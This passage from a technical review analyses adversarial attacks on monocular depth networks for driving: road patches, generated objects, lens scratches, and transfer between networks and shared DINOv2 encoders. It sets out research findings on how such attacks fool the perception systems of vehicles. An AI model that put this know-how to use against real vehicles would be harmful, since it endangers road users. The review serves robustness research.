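| DPT | Foundation | 5.589 | 3.562 | 4.314 | 4.488 | 0.999 |

In all eight networks, the patch affected at least 83 percent of the obstacle on average, and estimated depth changed least for cars. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this, but cars are common in KITTI, and a familiar object may give a network depth cues besides the road.

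### The averages by kind

The group figures below are calculated from Liu and colleagues' results, which they do not group by kind themselves.

| Group | Networks | Mean MRSR | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | DepthHints, Monodepth2, ManyDepth | 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.92–2.49 |
| Transformer | The other five | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.31–4.49 |
| Self-supervised | DepthHints, Monodepth2, ManyDepth | 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.92–2.49 |
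| Supervised on one dataset | AdaBins, GLPN | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.40–1.83 |
| Foundation | MiDaS, Depth Anything, DPT | 1.77 | 0.50 | 0.31–4.49 |

Convolutional networks and transformers have the same mean shift to two decimal places. This is a coincidence that depends on DPT, without which the transformer mean falls to 0.76. Removing DPT would lower the foundation mean even more, from 1.77 to about 0.4. Foundation models have the largest mean shift of the three kinds of network but the smallest median shift.

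The highest and lowest mean MRSR for the three kinds of network differ by 0.65, while MRSR within the foundation group alone ranges from 0.31 to 4.49. The kind of network accounts for about 4 percent of the variance among the eight networks' averages, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would account for 29 percent on average. So these results give no sign that the kind of network matters, although eight networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

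The effects of training signal and architecture also cannot be separated in these results, because the three convolutional networks are the three self-supervised ones. If self-supervision made a network easier to attack and convolution made it harder, the two effects could cancel out.

Liu and colleagues report no error bars, but a second experiment partly repeats the first. They optimized new patches for one type of obstacle at a time and tested each patch on all three types. DPT, Monodepth2 and AdaBins again had the three largest average shifts, and Depth Anything, MiDaS and GLPN the three smallest, both on the obstacle type used for optimization and on the other two. The large differences between networks are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the optimization.

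In that experiment, patches were less effective on types of obstacle they were not made for. They kept 89 percent of their average effect against MiDaS and 81 percent against Depth Anything, but only 25 percent against GLPN. Against the other five networks, they kept between 58 and 69 percent.

### Which network was "DPT"?

The most vulnerable network in the table, listed as "DPT", may not be the one that Ranftl and colleagues trained on ten datasets. Liu and colleagues cite the DINOv2 paper for it, although their bibliography also lists the paper that introduced DPT. DINOv2's developers released depth networks that combine a DINOv2 encoder with a DPT head trained on either NYU Depth v2 or KITTI. If Liu and colleagues used the KITTI version, its depth training would place it with the supervised networks, making the supervised mean 2.24 and the foundation mean about 0.4.

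The size of the shifts partly supports this reading. An MRSR of 5.59 would move a pedestrian from 12 metres away to 79 metres, just under the 80-metre limit common in networks trained on KITTI. But the second experiment gave an MRSR of 6.95 for pedestrians, which would move the same pedestrian to 95 metres, above that limit, unless the network's original estimate was less than 12 metres.

If the entry is a DINOv2 network, its architecture is close to that of Depth Anything, and one of the two would have an MRSR nine times as high as the other. The difference would then have to come from their depth training, encoder size or output format rather than their general design.

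The labels for AdaBins and MiDaS are also doubtful. Liu and colleagues class AdaBins as a transformer, but its encoder is convolutional and only a small module near the output is a transformer. With AdaBins moved to the convolutional group, the means are 1.59 for convolutional networks and 1.42 for transformers. All four convolutional networks would then have a higher MRSR than every transformer except DPT. That pattern depends on MiDaS being a transformer, as Liu and colleagues say it is, but the paper they cite for it describes the early convolutional version.

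### Raw outputs and unequal settings

Liu and colleagues calculated MRSR from each network's raw output, so an unknown shift in that output changes the score. They state that all eight networks output relative depth, but AdaBins and GLPN predict depth in metres, and the standard MiDaS and Depth Anything models output disparity. They don't explain how they converted disparity into a value that increases with distance, and the choice of conversion could change the ranking.

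Suppose they scaled disparity to run from 0 at the farthest point to 1 at the nearest, and then subtracted it from 1. If the nearest visible point is at 5 metres and the farthest is sky, an obstacle at 12 metres has a value of 0.58. The value cannot exceed 1, so MRSR cannot exceed 0.71 even if the network predicts that the obstacle is as far away as the sky. Depth Anything's score of 0.497 would then correspond to a shift from 12 metres to 39, nearly as large as the shift to 42 metres implied by Monodepth2's score.

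This is only a guess about the method, but Depth Anything's three scores are consistent with it. The highest is only 10 percent above the lowest, while in every other network the gap is at least 40 percent. A ceiling on the score would produce such a small gap. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so this should be easy to check.

The attack settings also differed. MiDaS and DPT had a higher step limit, but that alone can't explain the ranking, because one of them has the lowest score and the other the highest.

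The penalty on the patch's appearance was weighted twice as heavily for DPT and the three self-supervised networks as for the other four. A larger weight leaves the attacker less freedom, yet the average MRSR was 2.26 for the first group and 0.76 for the second. The gap might have been wider with equal weights. However, the loss adds this penalty to an output in the network's own units, so the same penalty restricts an attack more if the output runs from 0 to 1 than if it is in metres. It is therefore hard to say which networks the settings favored.

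All images were 1,024 by 320 pixels, a standard input size for Monodepth2. Depth Anything normally runs on larger images and requires dimensions that are multiples of 14. Neither 1,024 nor 320 is a multiple of 14, so its images must have been resized or padded in a further step that the paper does not describe.

### Generated objects in real street scenes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, used ordinary-looking objects instead of patches. An image generator adds an object, such as a traffic cone or a pile of leaves, whose appearance changes the predicted depth of something else in the scene. They tested up to four objects per scene on 459 KITTI scenes and ran Liu and colleagues' road patch on the same scenes. The table gives MRSR.

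| Attack | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| One generated object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Four generated objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The first three networks are self-supervised. MonoDEVSNet combines self-supervision on real video with depth labels from a virtual world.

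Depth Anything has the lowest score in every row, but its advantage depends heavily on the attack. Its MRSR is about a fifth of the self-supervised average for the road patch, four-fifths for one generated object and three-fifths for four. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried three older ways of steering the image generator that makes the objects, and with two of them DepthHints scored lower than Depth Anything.

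In Chen, Wang and colleagues' test, the road patch was 5 to 12 times less effective than in Liu and colleagues' own test of the same four networks. Differences between the scenes probably explain much of this. Liu and colleagues placed every obstacle directly beyond the patch, while Chen, Wang and colleagues targeted real objects where they stood, including parked cars and pedestrians beside the road. Chen, Wang and colleagues also saved the images as JPEGs, which can remove fine detail from a patch. The road patch was their baseline, so they had less reason to tune it.

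The scores were lower, but the four networks ranked in the same order as in Liu and colleagues' test: Monodepth2, DepthHints, ManyDepth, Depth Anything. There is a 1 in 24 chance of four networks matching in order at random. The order of the three self-supervised networks is fairly convincing because they share an output format. Depth Anything's place is less certain because both studies used MRSR and could share the same error.

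Chen, Wang and colleagues describe all five networks as trained on KITTI. For Depth Anything, this may mean a version fine-tuned to predict depth in metres. Its output format would then not be a problem, but the network would have been trained partly with supervision on the test dataset, and its lower score would be weaker evidence about foundation models in general.

### Scratches on the lens

In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared two self-supervised networks with one they describe as supervised. Their attack is a pair of small scratches on the camera's lens or protective cover. When a bright light such as a headlight hits a scratch, a streak appears in the image and changes the predicted distance of the vehicle near the streak. They simulated the streaks on 892 frames from 33 scenes in nuScenes, another driving dataset, and chose the scratches separately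 for each network, with the same search budget.

The score is the change in predicted distance as a percentage of the true distance. Only DCPI-Depth needed a fitted scale, which He and colleagues fitted on the clean image and reused for the attacked one. This makes the comparison fairer than one based on raw outputs.

| Network | Kind | Day, closer | Day, farther | Night, closer | Night, farther |
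|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Self-supervised | −20.3 | +14.3 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| DCPI-Depth | Self-supervised | −9.3 | +5.0 | −8.8 | +35.9 |
| md4all | Supervised | −15.7 | +11.5 | −32.4 | +23.0 |

In three of the four columns, md4all falls between the two self-supervised networks, so the training signal does not predict which network the scratches affect most. The direction of the attack matters more. At night, DCPI-Depth had the smallest shift of the three toward the camera and the largest away from it. Even random scratches shifted DCPI-Depth's estimates 6.2 percent farther on average and Monodepth2's 7.8 percent closer.

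The order of the networks changes again on scenes and vehicles that He and colleagues did not use to choose the scratches. In the daytime attack meant to make vehicles appear closer, the shift was 13.0 percent for Monodepth2, 6.1 percent for DCPI-Depth and 3.6 percent for md4all.

The "supervised" label may also be wrong. md4all comes in versions trained with and without lidar labels. He et al. say their version learned from metric depth labels, but they also say it shares a backbone with Monodepth2, which is true of the version trained without lidar. If they used that version, the study has no supervised network. Either way, it has no foundation depth model.

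### Attacks tested mainly on self-supervised networks

Several other physical attacks were tested mostly or only on self-supervised networks, so they offer little or no comparison between kinds. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, covered simulated vehicles with an adversarial texture and tested four such networks. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, disguised a road patch as a manhole cover and tested Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth. The main tests of π-Jack, which places ordinary objects such as poles and ladders in a scene, used the same three. Zheng, Hu and colleagues chose them because they need no measured depth for training and resemble the systems that Tesla and Waymo use. That is a sensible choice for studying a realistic threat, but the main results don't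 cover the other kinds.

These studies show that networks of the same kind can differ widely. The adversarial texture changed the predicted depth of vehicles by an average of 12.75 metres in Monodepth2, but by only 2.24 metres in RobustDepth. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute RobustDepth's resistance to its training on simulated bad weather. That may explain its resistance to textures, but training for bad conditions does not protect against every physical attack. The scratches shifted the estimates of md4all, which was designed for night and rain, by up to 32 percent at night.

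Monodepth2 had the largest shift of the self-supervised networks under the road patch, the four generated objects, the texture and the manhole cover. It may be easier to attack, but it was also the main target in the manhole study and the network used to test the parts of the generated-object and texture methods. Attack settings that work well on Monodepth2 could make other networks look more robust than they are, including Depth Anything in the test with generated objects.

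Tests with real cameras compare the three kinds of network even less. Liu and colleagues photographed a printed road patch with a model car at a scale of about 1:50, Chen, Wang and colleagues placed printed objects at a test site, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues put their texture on a 1:24 model car. All three groups used only Monodepth2 for these tests. He and colleagues filmed an approaching car through scratched covers, and the only depth network they tested was md4all.

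## Whether an attack made for one depth network works on another

An attack computed on one depth network usually does much less damage to another. The main exceptions are patches transferred between closely related self-supervised networks. There is most reason to expect transfer between current foundation models that share a DINOv2 encoder, but no published study appears to have tested it. A network that resists attacks made for other networks can still be very easy to attack directly.

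### Measuring transfer

Let $E_{\mathrm{clean}}$ be the target network's error on clean images, $E_{\mathrm{own}}$ its error under a white-box attack and $E_{\mathrm{borrowed}}$ its error under an attack computed on a surrogate. The transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{E_{\mathrm{borrowed}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}}{E_{\mathrm{own}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the borrowed attack does as much damage as the target's own, and 0 means it does none.

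A linear approximation shows what the ratio depends on. Let $g_t$ be the target's estimate of a car's distance and $g_s$ the surrogate's. If the attacker takes a single FGSM step on $g_s$, the resulting change in $g_t$, divided by the change from the target's own FGSM step, is

$$T \approx \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(\partial_j g_s)\,\partial_j g_t}{\sum_j |\partial_j g_t|} = 2p - 1$$

where $\partial_j$ is the derivative with respect to pixel value $j$. The number $p$ is the share of the target's total gradient that lies at pixel values where the two networks' gradients have the same sign. If the signs agree only by chance, $p$ is about 0.5 and the attack does not transfer.

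Multiplying the target's gradient by ten makes the target network ten times as sensitive but leaves $T$ unchanged. The ratio therefore measures whether two networks are sensitive to the same changes, not how sensitive either one is.

### Transfer among six self-supervised networks

Mathew and colleagues tested their universal perturbations and patches on networks other than the ones they were made for. At $\eta = 0.05$, Monodepth2's own perturbation raised its RMSE by 101 percent. Perturbations made for the other five networks raised it by 7 to 18 percent, for transfer ratios of 0.07 to 0.18. In the linear approximation, even the highest ratio would mean that the signs agree on only 59 percent of the gradient.

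The table gives the rise in RMSE for each target, with ratios calculated from the published errors. The patches are 72 by 72 pixels, about 1 percent of the image. The table includes no results for patches made for B2F and used on other networks.

| Target | Own perturbation | Borrowed | Ratio | Own patch | Borrowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SfMLearner | 34% | 2–10% | 0.04–0.30 | 43% | 1–22% | 0.02–0.52 |
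| DDVO | 100% | 4–16% | 0.04–0.16 | 26% | 2–7% | 0.06–0.28 |
| B2F | 31% | 7–17% | 0.23–0.56 | 18% | 4–10% | 0.22–0.57 |
| SCSFM | 25% | 3–14% | 0.14–0.57 | 37% | 0–26% | 0.00–0.71 |
| Monodepth1 | 31% | 2–7% | 0.05–0.21 | 20% | 6–19% | 0.31–0.93 |
| Monodepth2 | 101% | 7–18% | 0.07–0.18 | 13% | 10–12% | 0.81–0.95 |

Perturbations made for other networks damaged B2F and Monodepth2 almost equally, but B2F's ratios are about three times as high. Each ratio divides that damage by the damage from a white-box attack, which is made for the network itself, and the white-box attack on B2F raised its error by only 31 percent. A high ratio can therefore mean that the white-box attack was weak.

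Monodepth2's own patch raised its RMSE by 13 percent, and patches made for other networks raised it nearly as much. Either all the patches exploit a common weakness, or most of the damage comes from covering 1 percent of the image with any busy pattern. Testing a random patch of the same size would show which.

The results also change with the metric. Monodepth2's transfer ratios for patches fall from 0.81–0.95 to 0.07–0.34 when measured in AbsRel. On DDVO, the patch made on Monodepth2 gave an AbsRel of 0.1577, compared with 0.1575 for DDVO's own patch. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that the white-box search did not find the strongest patch.

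One apparent case of very strong transfer is probably a copying error. The supplement lists a 284 percent rise in B2F's AbsRel, to 0.5703, under the perturbation made for DDVO. It lists the same two figures for DDVO under that perturbation, and B2F's RMSE rose by only 16 percent in the same test.

### One perturbation for two networks

Wong and colleagues also tested their scene-rescaling perturbations on other networks. The perturbations were meant to make the scene appear 5 or 10 percent closer or farther, and the limit on pixel changes ranged from about half a grey level to 5 grey levels. The score is the relative error from the attacker's target, so a lower score means a more successful attack. If the target is 10 percent farther away, a network unaffected by the perturbation scores about 9 percent.

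Perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and either Monodepth1 or Monodepth2. They transferred somewhat between the two Monodepth networks, which have similar architectures and losses, at the smallest budget, but less as the budget grew. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations overfit to the network they were made for. This is plausible, since a larger budget allows many ways to reach the target on one network, and most of them may not work on another.

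They also added the perturbations made separately for the two networks. At the smallest budget, the sum worked almost as well on each network as that network's own perturbation, but at larger budgets it worked less well. A nearly linear network would behave this way for small changes, because the effects of the two perturbations add up and the one made for the other network contributes little. The sum can also change a pixel by up to twice the original budget.

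At every budget, a single perturbation optimized for both networks was as effective on each as one made for that network alone. Wong and colleagues conclude that the networks share a vulnerable space, but at the larger budgets the result does not require one. If the two gradients are unrelated, with normally distributed entries of the same typical size, one FGSM step on their sum achieves $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71 percent, of the full effect on each network. At the largest budget, the single-network attacks reached their targets almost exactly, so they had more strength than they needed.

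The results at the smallest budget are better evidence for a shared weakness. The single-network attack still missed a 10 percent change by about 3 percent at that budget, so a 29 percent loss of strength should have been visible. The joint attack showed no such loss, which suggests that the two networks' gradients partly align.

Wong and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks neither transfer nor run in real time, "so we are safe for now". Their joint perturbation weakens the point about transfer, because an attacker who knows that a car uses one of several public networks can attack all of them together. With $k$ unrelated networks, the same calculation gives $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the full effect on each, or half for four networks. A joint attack does not help against a network whose weights the attacker lacks, unless that network resembles one of those attacked.

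### Patches that transfer in one direction

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) report the strongest transfer, measured in metres, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*. For each of three self-supervised networks, they made a patch for the back of a black SUV and tested it on all three networks. The table shows the mean error in the vehicle's estimated depth, in metres.

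| Patch made on | Tested on ManyDepth | Tested on DepthHints | Tested on Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManyDepth | 5.88 | 1.93 | 4.65 |
| DepthHints | 0.52 | 10.03 | 9.04 |
| Monodepth2 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 12.84 |

The patch made on DepthHints has a transfer ratio of 0.70 on Monodepth2, but the patch made on Monodepth2 has a ratio of only 0.19 on DepthHints. Transfer between two closely related networks can therefore depend heavily on the direction. This may be because Monodepth2 has weaknesses that other networks don't share, and a patch made on it exploits those first. A patch made on a more resistant network has to exploit other weaknesses, which Monodepth2 may also have. ManyDepth may resist patches made on other networks because it also uses neighbouring video frames.

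Mathew and colleagues' patches show the same pattern in RMSE. Patches made on Monodepth2 raised the other networks' errors by at most 6 percent, while patches made on the other networks worked on Monodepth2 nearly as well as its own. The pattern disappears in AbsRel, so the agreement between the two studies is limited. Still, researchers often develop attacks on Monodepth2, and these results suggest that it may be a poor surrogate, because using it alone could make transfer look weaker than it is.

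Patches transferred more reliably between vehicles than between networks. Cheng, Liang and colleagues used Monodepth2 to make patches for an SUV, a sedan and a truck, then tested each patch on the other two vehicles. The transfer ratios were 0.46 to 0.85 between vehicles and 0.05 to 0.70 between networks.

### From a transformer to other networks

Ercolino and colleagues swapped their drone-image patches between DPT-Hybrid and the convolutional FCRN. The patch made on DPT-Hybrid raised FCRN's RMSE by 4 to 6 percent, depending on the depth cap, and the patch made on FCRN raised DPT-Hybrid's RMSE by 5 to 7 percent. The damage is similar in both directions, but the transfer ratios are 0.06 to 0.08 for FCRN and 0.68 to 0.86 for DPT-Hybrid. DPT-Hybrid's ratios are higher because its own patch raised its RMSE by only 5 to 11 percent.

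Much of this damage may come simply from covering part of the scene, since most of the error on DPT-Hybrid was in the covered area. A plain grey disc might cause about as much damage.

Liu and colleagues made road patches using surrogate networks such as DPT and tested them on other networks. The average relative depth shift (MRSR) was 0.009 for pedestrians, −0.023 for cars and −0.067 for roadblocks. At −0.067, a roadblock 12 metres away would appear to be 11.2 metres away, although the attack was meant to make it look farther. In white-box attacks, the average MRSR across all eight networks was 1.507.

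Three methods meant to improve transfer gave scores from −0.064 to 0.011. One attacks several surrogates together. The other two leave out or smooth parts of a transformer's gradient. They were designed for vision transformers, so there is less reason to expect them to help against convolutional targets.

The attacks fail to transfer even though all eight networks rely on the road near an obstacle to estimate its depth. In the linear approximation, transfer depends on the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which indicates whether brightening that pixel makes the obstacle appear closer or farther. Two networks can both rely on the road but differ in these signs, and so need completely different patches. The maps that revealed the networks' reliance on the road don't show this difference because they use the gradient's absolute value.

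The published scores are also averages of signed shifts, so shifts in estimated depth toward and away from the camera could cancel out. He and colleagues found such opposite effects when they tested lens scratches made for one network on others in night scenes. Scratches made for other networks pushed DCPI-Depth's estimates farther away but pulled those of Monodepth2 and md4all closer. Random scratches also shifted DCPI-Depth's and Monodepth2's estimates in these directions, so some of this transfer is probably an effect that any streak of light would have. Scratches made for depth networks also caused object detectors to lose 13 to 52 percent of their targets.

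Ratios close to 1 have appeared only between self-supervised networks, or where the attack made for the target network was itself weak. This might mean that attacks transfer more easily between networks of the same kind than between different kinds. However, no single experiment has covered enough same-kind and mixed pairs to test this, and the self-supervised networks also share an architecture and a training dataset.

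### The argument from a shared encoder

All these networks had encoders that were trained separately or that changed a great deal from a shared starting point. Many current depth models start from DINOv2, whose weights are public. An attacker could compute a perturbation that greatly changes DINOv2's features without knowing which depth model will receive the image. If the perturbation makes the encoder's features unusable for every depth head, the same image might fool Depth Anything, VGGT and a manufacturer's private model.

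The evidence supports this argument for a frozen encoder. The feature attack by Kowalczuk and colleagues and the attention attack by Silva and colleagues both raised depth error substantially without using the depth head. An image altered in this way would probably raise the error of two depth networks that have the same frozen DINOv2 but different heads.

Pulfer and colleagues tested whether encoder attacks made for one task also work on another, but they did not test depth. On DINOv2, an attack made for classification did 85 to 93 percent as much damage to segmentation as an attack made for segmentation. An attack made for segmentation did 55 to 58 percent as much damage to classification as one made for classification. Attacks on the patch features were almost fully effective on both tasks.

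Transfer between different encoders was much less reliable. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 public vision transformers from seven pretraining methods and found only moderate transfer, with no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same model family, but still inconsistent. An attack computed on the small DINOv2 may therefore fail against a depth model built on the large one. In the classification tests in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), however, attacks transferred especially well between transformers pretrained with the original DINO.

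Fine-tuning is probably the biggest obstacle to transfer. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on public encoders, applied them to versions tuned for ImageNet classification, and measured accuracy on ten easily distinguished classes. The feature attack on DINOv2 reduced accuracy to 0.2 percent with the original encoder and to 10.4 percent after low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices. After full fine-tuning, accuracy under the attack was 92.4 percent with DINOv2 and 87.3 and 84.5 percent with two other encoders.

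Depth Anything is closer to full fine-tuning, since its developers trained the whole encoder for depth. The first version was also trained with a loss that kept its features near DINOv2's, which might preserve some of DINOv2's weaknesses. But two networks can have similar features on clean images and still have different gradients. The high accuracy after fine-tuning may also hide some damage, because a classifier stays correct until another class scores higher, while any change in the relevant features can shift a depth estimate.

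*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuned classifiers. Attacks that used only the public encoder were almost as strong as white-box attacks, however the target had been tuned. The study covered 352 models from 21 encoder families and about 20,000 comparisons, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes it as a chapter. The two results might differ because fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights much more in some cases than in others. If so, a depth model trained on millions of images is more likely to resemble Pulfer and colleagues' fully tuned networks.

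Differences in image processing can also keep an attack from transferring. Pulfer and colleagues note that their attack works less well after the image is resized or flipped, and depth models often resize the camera image differently. An attacker would have to optimize the perturbation over several image sizes, as patch designers already do.

The closest published test on depth is by Ercolino and colleagues, who swapped patches between DPT-Hybrid and FCRN, which both contain an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They expected some transfer if the patches worked by disrupting this shared part, but found little. In images with heavy fog or snow, patches made for another network had effects similar to those of DPT-Hybrid's own patch, and they suggest the encoder might be the reason. Both networks were trained further after starting from the pretrained ResNet-50, so the swap also tests fine-tuned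 encoders.

A more direct test would use one size of DINOv2 with two depth heads, first with the encoder frozen and then with each network fully trained separately. Attacks could target either the features or the depth output. If attacks transferred well only with the frozen encoder, shared pretraining would be a much smaller risk for models such as Depth Anything.

### Poor transfer and real robustness

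Transfer can be a misleading measure of robustness, because a robust network can have a higher transfer ratio than a fragile one. Cheng and colleagues trained three hardened copies of Monodepth2. When an attack could change a tenth of the object's pixels, an attack computed on the original network shifted that network's depth estimate by 6.08 metres. Attacks computed on the hardened copies shifted it by 0.52, 1.09 and 2.65 metres, giving transfer ratios of 0.09 to 0.44. For the copy hardened by view synthesis, an attack computed on the original network was about as effective as the copy's own, a ratio of about 1, but both shifted its estimate by only 0.25 metres.

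The query-based Square attack gives a similar result. With 5,000 queries, it shifted the original Monodepth2's estimate by 0.92 metres, 9 percent of the 10.22-metre shift from a white-box gradient attack with the same budget. On the hardened view-synthesis copy, it shifted the estimate by 0.42 metres, 45 percent of the gradient attack's 0.93 metres.

The weak result on the original network is due to the search method, since the gradient attack shows that far more damaging images exist. More suitable searches may find them without access to the network's weights. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BadPart*, developed a black-box patch attack for tasks such as depth and optical flow. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected light patterns onto a real object and improved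 them with an evolutionary search. Because they tested each candidate in the physical scene, the search accounted for the projector and the surroundings. The attack made parts of the object disappear from the depth map.

An attacker may also be able to obtain the network's weights. Liu and colleagues argue that someone could rent the same model of car as the victim's and reverse-engineer its depth network. When attacks transfer poorly between networks, a manufacturer gains some protection by keeping its network private, but loses it if the weights leak or if every car runs the same copy and one owner extracts it.
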